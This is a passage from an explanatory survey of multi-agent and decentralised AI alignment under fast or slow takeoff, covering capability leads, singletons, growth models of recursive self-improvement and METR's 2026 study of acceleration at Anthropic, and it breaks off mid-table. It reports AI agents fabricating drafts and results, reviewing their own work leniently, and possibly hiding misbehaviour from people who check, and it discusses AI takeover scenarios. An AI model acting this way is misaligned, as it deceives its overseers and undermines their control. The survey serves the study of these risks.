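# Multi-agent and decentralised approaches to AI alignment under rapid capability gain

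## What the question is and the terms it uses

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system, or a group of them, pursue what the people responsible for it intend without harming others. Most research studies one system at a time. A developer trains a model, tests it, and tries to judge whether its good behaviour will last outside the test. Other researchers expect there to be many AI systems with many owners, and look for safety in the ways those systems could limit one another. Such an arrangement is a decentralised solution because it relies on many parties and does not need any one system or authority to be right.

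Such proposals borrow from the study of multi-agent systems, in which several software agents, each with its own information and goals, act in a shared environment. Robots sharing a warehouse floor are one example. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, report that groups of advanced AI agents already trade million-dollar assets and recommend actions to commanders in battle. They add that a growing number of safety proposals are implicitly multi-agent, while most safety research still studies single systems.

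The proposals usually assume that no participant is far stronger than the rest. But some writers expect one system to become stronger than all the others combined during a takeoff, the transition from roughly human-level AI to AI far more capable than people. The question is whether methods built for agents of similar ability still work for AI systems of very unequal ability, and how much the answer depends on whether the takeoff is fast and whether it leaves one developer ahead.

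### Safety from mutual checks

The separation of powers in a constitution is a familiar human example of a decentralised solution. A legislature makes the law, a government carries it out and courts settle disputes. The constitution's drafters don't need to assume that ministers or judges are good people, because each branch can block or punish the others. But each branch needs some real power over the others. If a president commands an army that ignores the courts, the courts can't enforce the constitution.

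*Artificial Organisations* (Waites, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents. It argues that human institutions get reliable results from unreliable people through audits and divided duties, so groups of AI agents might do the same. To test this, Waites built a writing system in which one agent drafts a text and another, which has all the source documents, checks whether they support the draft. A third judges the quality of the argument but cannot open the sources, so that knowing them does not bias its judgement. Over 474 small tasks, the checking agent classed 52% of the drafts it reviewed as fabricated. About 69% of the projects were completed, after an average of 4.3 rounds of revision. When Waites asked for a literature review that the system's materials could not support, the system first tried to invent content. Over five rounds, it moved to refusing and suggesting what it could do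 instead, without being instructed to refuse.

Waites acknowledges that these are observations from a working system, not a controlled experiment. For the question of unequal ability, it matters more that every agent ran on the same family of models, Claude 4.5, so the checker was presumably about as able as the writer. The results give no evidence about a writer far cleverer than its checker, or about one able to break the access controls that keep the roles apart.

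*AgentCity* (2026) copies the constitutional model more literally, for an economy of agents with different owners. The agents legislate, software executes the rules, and humans adjudicate. Every agent traces back to a human owner, who bears the penalties for what it does. Its thesis is that, under this structure, agents aligned with their owners will form a population aligned with society. Hammond and colleagues had already cast doubt on this by arguing that agents that serve their owners faithfully will still come into conflict where the owners' interests diverge. *AgentCity* relies on the penalties to solve this problem, which presupposes that a court can still find and punish the owner of the strongest agent.

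A separate reason to decentralise concerns values. *Positive Alignment* (2026) favours spreading oversight across many legitimate centres because people disagree about what is good, and a single centre would impose one set of values everywhere. This reason would hold even if a central overseer never made a mistake.

### Speed, continuity and locality

Takeoff has three separate properties that people often conflate when they call it fast or slow. Speed is how long takeoff lasts in clock time. Continuity is whether progress follows earlier trends or breaks from them. Locality is whether one system or developer ends up far ahead of everyone else. If none does, the takeoff is called distributed.

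Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, draws finer distinctions. Suppose A is a level of frontier AI capability and B is a much higher and riskier one. A fast takeoff gets from A to B very rapidly. A discontinuous takeoff gets there much faster than extrapolating from history would predict. A concentrated takeoff, Carlsmith's name for a local one, leaves one actor or group with much more powerful AI than anyone else, and that actor may itself be an AI system. An intelligence explosion is a period of explosive growth that AI causes by feeding back into the research that improves AI. Recursive self-improvement more narrowly means that one system improves itself, then uses its improved abilities to do so again.

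None of these implies the others. An intelligence explosion could happen across a whole industry without any single system rewriting itself, and a feedback loop can fade before it produces an explosion. A takeoff might also be fast without a feedback loop. The standard example is a hardware overhang, where plenty of computing power is already in place and only the right program is missing, so the first working system is soon followed by very many more.

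In the book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom used "fast" only for takeoffs lasting minutes, hours or days. Decentralised methods depend on whether courts, regulators and rival developers have time to act, so a looser definition is more useful here. A fast takeoff is one too short for institutions to respond, such as weeks or months. The word "slow" is misleading because it can describe very rapid change. *Takeoff*, a chapter in the AI safety textbook of the French Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA, cites a description of slow takeoff as an Industrial Revolution running 10 to 100 times faster. The forum essay *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* objects that a "slow" takeoff could be quicker overall, and prefers the terms "smooth" and "sharp". A smooth takeoff that starts early can reach a given level of capability sooner than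 a sharp one that starts late.

Continuous progress matters mainly because it can give developers warning of problems. If progress is smooth, they can try a safety measure on a weaker system and have some confidence that it will work on the next one. Carlsmith doubts that warnings will be enough, because more capable systems are better at predicting which misbehaviour people will catch. Visible failures may therefore become rarer even if the underlying problem remains.

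### Leads, decisive advantage and singletons

A capability lead is the gap between the strongest system and the next, and it can be measured in time or in ability. The faster capability grows, the larger the gap in ability that a given lead in time produces. Suppose two developers follow the same path, capability doubles every *d* months, and one developer is *L* months ahead. The leader is then 2^(*L*/*d*) times as capable as the follower. With a six-month lead, that is a factor of about 1.4 if capability doubles every year and 64 if it doubles every month. These figures are only illustrative, since capability has no agreed unit, but this effect of speed is why most writers expect fast takeoffs to be local more often than slow ones.

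Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reader's guide to a chapter of Bostrom's book, reports that leading technology projects in history were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. In the model above, the follower arrives six months after the leader whatever the doubling time. The outcome depends on whether the leader can do something irreversible in those six months.

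Bostrom calls a lead that permits this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough technological and other superiority to dominate the world completely, against all opposition combined. It depends on who controls what, as well as on ability. Grace notes that the copies of one AI program could out-produce the rest of humanity and still hold no such advantage, if different parties controlled the copies. Readers of the guide argued over whether Cortés and Pizarro had such an advantage. A few hundred Spaniards brought down empires of millions, but they were helped by diseases and large numbers of local allies. One reader, Daniel Kokotajlo, replied that an AI system could find allies too. If that is right, weaker parties would not necessarily unite against the strongest one.

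The holder of a decisive strategic advantage might use it to form a singleton, which *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. A world with several powers at the highest level is multipolar. The definition of a singleton covers a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic with great variety inside it, and a moral code that everyone enforces on everyone else, provided the code is strict enough to coordinate the whole society. A decentralised solution that worked extremely well might therefore become a singleton of this last kind, without a ruler.

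Bostrom sees advantages in a singleton, above all that it could end arms races and other problems that independent powers fail to solve. The drawback is that everything then depends on one power. When a single state goes wrong today, its people can leave, its neighbours can overtake it, and its reformers can copy better-run societies. A bad singleton would lack these corrections, which are much of what a decentralised solution tries to keep.

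### Four kinds of takeoff

Crossing speed with locality gives four cases.

| | Local takeoff | Distributed takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| **Fast** | The leader may outgrow every check before the other parties can use it. | The AI systems can still match one another, but human institutions fall behind all of them. |
| **Slow** | The other parties can see the lead growing, and their checks weaken unless they act in time. | Checks have time to work and improve; the threats are competition, collusion and gradual loss of human control. |

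The off-diagonal cells are also possible. A slow takeoff could still be local if one developer used the extra years to build up computing power and economies of scale that nobody else could match. A fast takeoff could be distributed. In a debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, the economist Robin Hanson expected growth fast enough to double the economy in months, with no project far ahead. General capability might even appear first as patchwork AGI, spread over a network of narrower agents and present in no single model.

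Software is easy to copy, and the judgments of thousands of copies of one model are hardly independent, so we can't tell which column the world is in just by counting agents. *Takeoff* compares a population of similar systems to a crop monoculture, because a flaw in their common design could affect all of them at once.

The outcomes in the distributed column are not safe by definition either. Carlsmith observes that chimpanzees are powerless even though no single human or institution rules the world. Many misaligned AI systems could together leave people in the same position. Wu (2022), in *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition*, a student dissertation, thinks people would be safer among several competing AIs than under one, because an AI that expected human extinction to benefit its rivals more than itself would try to prevent it. That may be true, but the protection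 would last only as long as human survival suited at least one of the competing AIs.

### How beliefs about takeoff change priorities

In August 2021, JP Addison posted *What are the top priorities in a slow-takeoff, multipolar world?* on the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do the most good with limited resources. Addison (2021) had for years assumed a fast takeoff with one winner, in which the priorities were to make the leading laboratories care about safety and to solve alignment as rigorously as possible, since there would be only one try. Now half-persuaded that takeoff would be slow and multipolar, Addison was much less sure what to do. Rigour seemed less essential in that case. Addison expected laboratories to be harder to persuade, because they would have more and more money at stake, and saw the greater danger as a race to the bottom in which each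 company cut safety to keep up with the others.

Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, answered that technical work was a top priority in both worlds because it could lower the alignment tax, which is the extra time, money or computing power that a safe system needs compared with an unsafe one. If one developer will win outright, a low tax makes it more likely that the winner will be a developer who accepts it. If there are many developers, all of them have to be persuaded to accept it. They might agree to 1% more training time, but they are much less likely to agree to a hundredfold increase in computing power and three more years of testing. Byrnes also warned against using a slow takeoff as a reason to wait, since ten years might not be long enough to solve the problem along the way, though a hundred would be.

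Another participant, Mauricio, doubted that a slow takeoff makes companies more careless. He argued that it makes small and medium-sized accidents more likely, and that these would frighten customers and regulators while there was still time to change the rules. Addison worried that if safety added, say, 10% to costs, a trillion-dollar company would pay that only under heavy public pressure. Mauricio gave several reasons why shareholders might be more willing to pay, and Addison granted that they were reasonable.

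The blogger Beren discusses the same question in *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026). He argues that if one AI dominates, alignment has to succeed at the first attempt and it matters enormously who finishes first, whereas if many AIs have similar strength, a badly aligned early system is a mistake that can be corrected in later ones. Beren doubts that the alignment researchers of 2015 could have aligned GPT-4 without having seen it or its precursors, because trial and error on earlier models produced the techniques that worked reasonably well. Racing also matters less when there are many AIs, since a developer a few months behind loses little besides market share.

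Beren and Addison mean different things by racing. Beren means the sprint to be first, which is pointless when no lead is decisive. Addison, who fears racing most in a multipolar world, means the steady pressure to cut costs, which has no end point. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* also takes this pressure seriously, arguing that even a population of AIs that starts out well aligned could drift, as systems that devote no resources to human welfare outcompete those that do. Retries help only if each round of systems is better than the last, and competition may make later rounds worse.

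## How fast AI systems could improve AI systems

Retries also take time. If a new generation of AI takes a year to build, people can study it before the next one arrives, but if it takes a month, they mostly can't. Those who expect the gap between generations to shrink point to a feedback loop in which AI systems do part of the research that goes into better AI. This research raises software efficiency, the capability a developer gets from a given amount of computing power. The same chips can then run more AI researchers, or better ones, which finish the next round sooner. The loop needs no new hardware, so it could run faster than anyone can build chip factories. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, adds that each round leaves less time to verify that a model is safe before it starts work on its successor.

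### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Christiano

The mathematician I. J. Good argued in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than people could design still better machines, so an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. Yudkowsky took up the argument in the 2000s and popularised the phrase "recursive self-improvement". Today's dispute over how fast self-improvement would proceed goes back to his disagreement with the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who set out the opposing view in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018). The two debated it in a series of published conversations in late 2021.

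Yudkowsky argued from evolution that a modest change in design can produce an enormous change in ability. A human brain is a few times larger than a chimpanzee's and has much the same structure, yet only humans went to the Moon. He thought AI could cross a similar line with little warning. Christiano replied that evolution had not been selecting apes for their ability to build technology, so it could overlook an easy gain for a very long time, whereas AI companies constantly search for profitable gains. He argued that before anyone has an AI that is excellent at improving AI, someone will already be using one that is mediocre at it. He therefore expected world output to double over some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Yudkowsky doubted that any such signal would appear in the economy, because regulation and slow adoption could keep AI out of most industries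 until very late.

They disagreed more about whether anyone would see rapid AI improvement coming than about how fast AI would eventually improve. If Christiano was right, AI should measurably speed up AI research well before it can do all of that research.

### When the loop speeds up

Economists have a standard model of how research turns into progress. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, start from it too, with other letters for the exponents:

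d*A*/d*t* = *A*^(1−*b*) × *R*^*k*

*A* is software efficiency, *R* is research effort, and d*A*/d*t* is the speed at which efficiency improves. The exponent *k* determines how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because twice as many researchers duplicate some of one another's work and make less than twice as many discoveries. The exponent *b* determines how much harder progress gets as the easy ideas run out. If *b* were 0, constant effort would produce a constant percentage gain every year, but when *b* is above 0, each further gain of the same percentage takes more effort.

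Now suppose AI does all the research, so that *R* grows in proportion to *A*. The growth rate of *A* is then proportional to *A*^(*k*−*b*), and each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(*b*−*k*) times as long as the one before. The doublings get shorter if *k*/*b* is greater than 1, but if it is less than 1 they get longer, even though no human is slowing the work down. Two sets of exponents that differ only in *b*, both with a first doubling of six months, show the effect.

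| | *k* = 0.6, *b* = 0.5 | *k* = 0.6, *b* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| *k*/*b* | 1.2 | 0.75 |
| Length of each doubling compared with the last | 0.93 | 1.15 |
| Length of the eleventh doubling | 3 months | 24 months |
| Time for the first ten doublings | 3.7 years | 10.1 years |

Even in the accelerating case, software takes nearly four years to double in efficiency ten times, a gain of about a thousandfold. That is too slow to count as a fast takeoff, which would require *k*/*b* well above 1 or a very short first doubling. If full automation cut the first doubling to one month, the same exponents would give the thousandfold gain in about seven and a half months. The initial jump in research speed when AI takes over the work can therefore matter as much as whether growth accelerates afterwards. In the accelerating case, the equation also gives infinite efficiency after about fifteen times the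 length of the first doubling, so it must stop being true before then.

Good's "unquestionably" therefore doesn't follow, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. Machines that design better machines can still run into diminishing returns. Their paper uses "self-sustaining acceleration" to mean progress that would keep speeding up even if the number of human researchers and chips stayed fixed. In industries from farming to semiconductors, ideas have become harder to find, so steady progress has needed more and more researchers. Studies of software find the same, including a 2025 study by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson for the research group Forethought. Without AI researchers to supply the extra effort, software progress would not accelerate on its own.

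The ratio *k*/*b* is hard to observe directly, but in a period of steady growth it equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, which makes the ratio 1. These inputs are rough, and their survey of the evidence includes an estimate that efficiency rises tenfold a year, which would make the ratio about 2.1.

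### Computing power and unautomated work

In those two cases, research effort rises in step with software efficiency. That assumption is generous, because AI research requires experiments, which need chips. By one estimate, about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs.

Davidson has explained the objection that limited computing power could stall a software-only intelligence explosion. Research requires both thinking and computing power, and much depends on how well one can replace the other. If they are complements, adding AI researchers without adding chips will leave the researchers waiting for results most of the time, and the feedback loop of AI improving AI will weaken. If they are substitutes, better thinking can make up for missing experiments.

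In an intermediate case, research effort is labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45, with weights that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt has suggested for a similar calculation. If computing power stays fixed while AI labour grows in proportion to *A*, research effort grows only as *A*^0.55. Growth then accelerates only if 0.55 × *k*/*b*, a convenient measure of the loop's strength, exceeds 1. For the exponents that gave acceleration before, this product is 0.66, and each doubling takes about an eighth longer than the last.

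In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated how far research labour and computing power can replace each other by fitting two versions of a production function to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Cunningham and colleagues, a group that includes Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive. They suggest a randomised experiment that would give research teams different amounts of labour and computing power, though they concede it would be expensive. A cheaper option is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the chips, or both.

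Work that AI can't do sets another limit. Suppose AI does 90% of the research instantly and people do the other 10% at their old speed. Research then goes ten times faster, and improving the AI further doesn't help until it can do some of the remaining work. Cunningham and Shetty (2026), in *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D*, compare an AI agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot picks the low-hanging fruit quickly, which looks impressive at first but is little evidence of how it will do with the fruit higher up.

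The same thing can happen inside a single model's software. If training depends on two processes that use equal amounts of computing power, and AI can improve only one of them, the total computing power needed can fall by at most half. Some components are also close to a natural ceiling. Code that already uses a chip at 50% of its capacity can become at most twice as efficient. Cunningham and colleagues expect "growth spurts" for these reasons, in which progress speeds up for a while and then stalls until AI learns to improve the component that is holding it back.

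Better algorithms may also need bigger computers to produce their full benefit. There is evidence that algorithmic progress so far has helped large training runs much more than small ones. If so, an automated laboratory might discover excellent methods but have to wait for the chips to use them.

But more capable AI also earns more revenue, which pays for chips and data to improve it further. Cunningham and colleagues, building on later work by Davidson and others, show that these economic loops add to the software loop, so progress could accelerate even if each loop was too weak to cause this on its own. The economic loops are slower, though, because they require building data centres. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

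None of these obstacles is certain to hold. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and employs two of the paper's authors, published a note alongside the paper in July that reviews the possible bottlenecks. METR found no overwhelming evidence for any of them and says that a long and rapid acceleration remains possible. It is least certain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms.

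### How much AI already speeds up research

People are poor judges of that link, so asking researchers is a simple but unreliable way to measure it. In early 2025 METR ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. In a follow-up, METR (2026) estimated that developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI and new recruits 4% faster, although neither result ruled out a slowdown. METR thinks the true gain was probably larger, because selection had removed some of the developers and tasks that benefited most. Randomised trials are harder to run once people no longer want to work without AI.

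Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried another approach in July 2026, based on the output of Anthropic's staff. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* had reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company warned that this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Kwa asked what the increase implied about a researcher's whole output, including the thinking, writing and discussion that AI might not speed up at all.

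If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and code and other work are moderately good substitutes, an eightfold rise in code produced raises total output by a factor of the square root of 8, or about 2.8. This estimate changes surprisingly little under other assumptions about substitution. If code is useless without matching amounts of other work, researchers will move time away from coding, so the eightfold rise must come from an enormous gain in coding speed, which frees many hours for other work. If code can easily replace other work, researchers will spend nearly all day coding, and a much smaller gain in speed is enough to explain the rise. For a wide range of assumptions between these extremes, the estimate stays within 3% of 2.8.

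The estimate is more sensitive to the quality of the code. Kwa gets 2.3 to 2.7 if AI mostly speeds up low-stakes code. In METR's early-2025 trial, developers with AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per finished task. Correcting for a middle value in that range lowers the estimate of researcher output to about twice the old level. Researchers may also write code they barely need because it is easy or enjoyable to write. Kwa's central estimate is around 2.5, and he notes that some of his colleagues disagree.

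If researchers get 2.8 times as much done, research speeds up by only about 1.8 times with Greenblatt's weights, because it also depends on chips. This helps to explain why Anthropic could say in April 2026 that AI had fallen well short of doubling its pace of progress, while its staff reported a fourfold gain in productivity. According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, a literal fourfold gain would mean that Anthropic had no preference between keeping its AI and having staff who worked four times as fast at everything, including meetings. Redwood thought that very unlikely.

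Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold figure anyway, as an upper limit, to test whether the loop can sustain itself. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. If *k*/*b* is 1, the loop sustains itself only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by at least 15%. One point is the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and its successor, 4.8. Claude models had gained 16 points since February 2025, and a fourfold productivity gain spread over those points comes to about 9% a point, roughly 0.6 of what the loop needs. With Kwa's figure of 2.5 instead of 4, the fraction is about 0.4.

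This seemingly reassuring result depends on the assumed growth in software efficiency. If efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold, the required gain falls from 15% to about 7% per point, and the fourfold figure meets the threshold. According to the paper, the gain per point is also probably rising. The calculation shows which numbers matter, but it can't establish whether Anthropic is above or below the threshold.

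### METR's study of Anthropic

The most direct measurement so far is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for eleven weeks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the METR staff held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal records of benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. They took no payment, but Anthropic gave them free use of its models for the work.

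METR compared how quickly benchmark scores rose before and after October 2025, including scores from models that Anthropic had not released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes the main result, that scores have since grown 1.9 times as fast (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Anthropic made about as much progress in one year as it would have made in two at its earlier rate. METR judges overall that improvement on well-specified tasks is about twice as fast as before, though it would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3.

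The unreleased models matter to this result. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who saw only the public models could argue for a single jump in spring 2026 and no lasting change in pace. According to Bot Mutiny, other choices in the analysis give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. If METR includes models from all developers, the figure drops to 1.4. The baseline may also partly explain the result. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's caution that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, and that the benchmarks favour tasks whose results are easy to check.

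METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. New staff, new data or a research breakthrough could have started it, but Rodriguez reports that these don't explain why it has lasted. METR's best guess is that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them about twelve times as productive, twice what they had reported for its predecessor a few months earlier. METR treats these answers as very weak evidence.

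Outsiders can't check the 80% figure. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, agreed with many of the conclusions and acknowledged that the cuts made them harder to check. The missing evidence also makes it harder to check METR's statement that it saw no major bottleneck for the next twelve months. METR's researchers changed their minds about bottlenecks several times during the study and have little confidence in that conclusion.

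Even if the estimate is right, a doubled pace does not prove that acceleration is self-sustaining. In the growth model, a loop with half the critical strength also doubles the rate of progress, provided that human effort and computing power keep growing as before and *k*/*b* is unchanged. Growth then settles at the new rate. Anthropic is still adding people and chips, so its recent record is consistent with both a growth rate that will level off and one that will keep rising. Measuring the rate again over the next year would help more to distinguish these cases than refining the estimate of 1.9.

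The doubling matters for Anthropic's own safety rules, which require extra precautions once AI lets the company make two years of progress in one. In August Anthropic said that it had not reached that point. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. If they had, Anthropic failed to recognise it, which would be a problem for any plan that relies on developers to notice an acceleration as it begins.

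### Research without human direction

Most of the gain at Anthropic came from people using AI as an assistant. CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI* reports METR's view that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important stages of training on its own. AI must be able to make such contributions before it can improve AI systems without people.

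Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, tested this by submitting three papers from its AI Scientist system to a conference workshop for peer review, and one scored high enough for acceptance. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks peer review is an unreliable test, and devised a harder one with colleagues. Huxiu's *别想了，AI还不能帮你做研究* (2026), a reprint of a Nature Portfolio article, describes these "shadow evaluations". The team gave an AI system the research questions behind two papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, and then asked the original authors to judge what it wrote. The system ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days and $3,000 of computing credit for each paper. One task was to find a way to control a chatbot's personality precisely, and the other was to build a fault detector for a type of neural network.

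The authors gave the resulting papers 2 and 1 out of 6. The system settled on a hypothesis too early and did not go back when a method failed. It reviewed its own work leniently, kept narrowing its conclusions until they meant very little, and left much of its time and computing budget unused. The engineering was not the problem. The system ran hundreds of experiments in a few days, reviewed the literature competently and caught some of its own fabrications.

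Two papers are a small sample, and the judges may have been hard to please because they had already solved the same problems themselves. Some researchers blamed the software around the model, which Kapoor's team is still improving. The model was also older than the internal ones that METR studied, the last of which Anthropic finished training in the autumn. Still, the failures are informative because they occurred in the part of research that is hardest to check automatically. If AI runs experiments a hundred times faster but people must still choose which ones are worth running, their judgement becomes the 10% that limits the overall speed of research.

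### The forecasts and what they dispute

METR's report led several forecasters to expect rapid progress sooner. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz reviews three days of talks that Christiano gave in November and an update from the same month by the AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam thinks such forecasts rest on the wrong data.

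| Forecaster | Forecast | Input on which it mainly depends |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down | How much AI already speeds up research |
| Christiano | Very rapid progress soon, with an AI takeover possible within 6 to 12 months | Whether alignment and security improve in time |
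| Mowshowitz | Somewhat less than a 50% chance of fully automated AI research in 2027 | How far a short, noisy trend will continue |
| Naam | Slower growth in useful ability than the leading forecasts assume | How well AI does real work, as opposed to benchmark tasks |

The AI Futures Project's forecasts have moved much earlier in a year. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), its director, Daniel Kokotajlo, brought forward his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. He uses the term for the point at which a company would sooner lose all its human programmers than stop using AI to program. The November update, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028. Its main new evidence is the estimated speed-up at one laboratory, so the forecast depends on an uncertain estimate. Small changes to such models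 also move the dates by years. A simplified version that Kwa published in February, listed in METR's *Notes*, put 99% automation of AI research at around 2032.

Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Christiano, who sits on OpenAI's board but was speaking in a personal capacity, as seeing a "reasonable chance" of mass deaths or an overthrown government within six months. His forecast depends on AI becoming dangerous as well as rapidly more capable, so someone could accept all his views on the pace of research and still expect safeguards to hold. The article adds that most people who fear such outcomes think they are more likely a few years away.

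The evidence fits Christiano's side of his exchange with Yudkowsky in one respect, because AI measurably sped up research while it was still mediocre at doing research alone. This early sign came from inside a laboratory, and the public saw only part of it. Yudkowsky's doubts that the economy would provide a warning have also held up so far. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten reported that AI had no effect on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

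Naam disputes how forecasts link AI capability to research progress. Many forecasts rely on METR's "time horizon", the length of task an AI can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a person would need. METR's tasks have answers that a computer can check. Naam compared the forecasts with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI in their own work, where tasks are messier and horizons much shorter. From June to October, the horizon inside OpenAI at 80% success grew far more slowly than either *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's chart had predicted. Consistent with this, one of METR's own studies found that project maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written code changes that pass a standard automated test.

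Naam and METR may both be right. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish the narrow capabilities that help to improve algorithms from the broad ones that most other work requires. The self-improvement loop depends on the narrow ones. AI could become much better at programming, mathematics and optimising its own training while improving slowly at messier jobs, in which case both the benchmark scores and Naam's data would be accurate. This is only somewhat reassuring for methods that rely on people or weaker systems to keep a strong AI in check, since breaking into a computer, like programming or mathematics, is a task whose result is easy to verify.

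Naam and METR also looked at different companies. Naam uses little or no data from Anthropic, because it has not published figures as detailed as OpenAI's, while Anthropic is the only company METR studied from the inside. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who is among the most alarmed, told readers that the debate most needs more and better concrete evidence. The companies already hold most of the figures that would help. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish how fast their software efficiency is growing, how they divide research spending between people and chips, and what share of technical advances comes from AI. If several developers published those three numbers, outsiders could estimate the strength of the loop at each one.

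## Whether a fast gain stays with one developer

Figures from several developers would also show whether those developers are speeding up together. Anthropic's gain leaves the others behind only if they can't buy, copy or rediscover whatever caused it. People who expect fast AI progress have disagreed since 2008 about how easily rivals could do this.

### The Hanson-Yudkowsky debate

In late 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about takeoff on their shared blog, Overcoming Bias. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, an e-book that Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in 2013, collects their posts along with a live debate from 2011. "Foom" is Yudkowsky's word for a sudden rise in an AI's capability. He predicted that one system would become far cleverer than anything else within weeks or even hours.

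Unlike most critics, who objected to the predicted speed, Hanson objected to the idea that the gain would stay with one developer. He thought machine intelligence might make the whole economy double every week to month, with AI developers, their suppliers and their customers all growing together. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em*, quotes his later description of the scenario he doubts, in which a small team with resources that are tiny on a global scale finds one big innovation in AI software, applies it and gets far ahead of everyone else.

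Yudkowsky thought that a few deep insights separated the AI of 2008 from human-level AI. He once guessed about ten, perhaps one or two of them really important. A small group could find that many without an industry behind it. Once an AI understood them, it could redesign itself, and each gain would help it make the next. He compared this to a chain reaction in a pile of uranium, which dies away if each neutron releases 0.9994 more on average but grows if each releases 1.0006. So a project just past the threshold could leave behind one just short of it.

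He also had reasons to think the gains would stay where they arose. AI programs in 2008 had very little in common, and none could make direct use of what another had learned. Even two AIs with the same source code would build their own concepts of an apple when they first saw one, and in effect store them in different languages. Improvements to the code would be just as hard to move between programs with different designs, so an AI could rewrite itself far more easily than it could sell the rewrite to another.

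Yudkowsky accepted that although engineers have used computers to design better computers for decades, no company or country has compounded its advantage until it ruled the world. He thought this was because a computer firm buys its chips and electricity from others and can't improve what happens inside their factories. A project that contains more of its own supply chain can reinvest more of each gain.

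Hanson thought intelligence consisted mostly of a huge collection of useful parts, which he called content, and that a system's overall design mattered much less. He therefore expected many developers adding and trading small parts to outpace any developer working alone. In a calculation meant to favour Yudkowsky, he supposed that one small project had twenty deep insights, each doubling its system's effectiveness. Together they would improve the system about a millionfold, which Hanson judged nowhere near enough for the project to overtake the world. He also had not seen such a run of insights in his own years as an AI researcher. He regarded incompatible designs as a stage that young technologies go through. Car makers, for example, tried steam before they converged on a standard design, and firms with common standards can share improvements.

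In a 2014 post on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, Hanson was still puzzled about why the feedback from better tools would be so much stronger inside one project than outside it. The whole world is already trying to write better software, he argued, and better tools help everyone who has them. A project could keep its discoveries secret, but it would then lose the revenue from selling them, which it needs to grow.

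During the debate, Yudkowsky described three ways technology could progress. If progress is smooth enough, no developer pulls far ahead, even when none of them share discoveries. If it is steeper, one developer will come to dominate if they all keep their discoveries to themselves, but not if they trade them. If it comes in sudden, large jumps, a single discovery can enable one developer to take over, however much they shared beforehand. Yudkowsky put nanotechnology (machines that assemble things atom by atom) in the second case and AI in the third. Decentralised solutions have the most to offer in the second case, because an agreement to share discoveries can then change who ends up with power.

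### How the predictions have fared

About fifteen years later, the essay *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* identified the claims that events had tested by then and put Hanson slightly ahead overall.

| Question | Yudkowsky | Hanson | Who did better, by the essay's reckoning |
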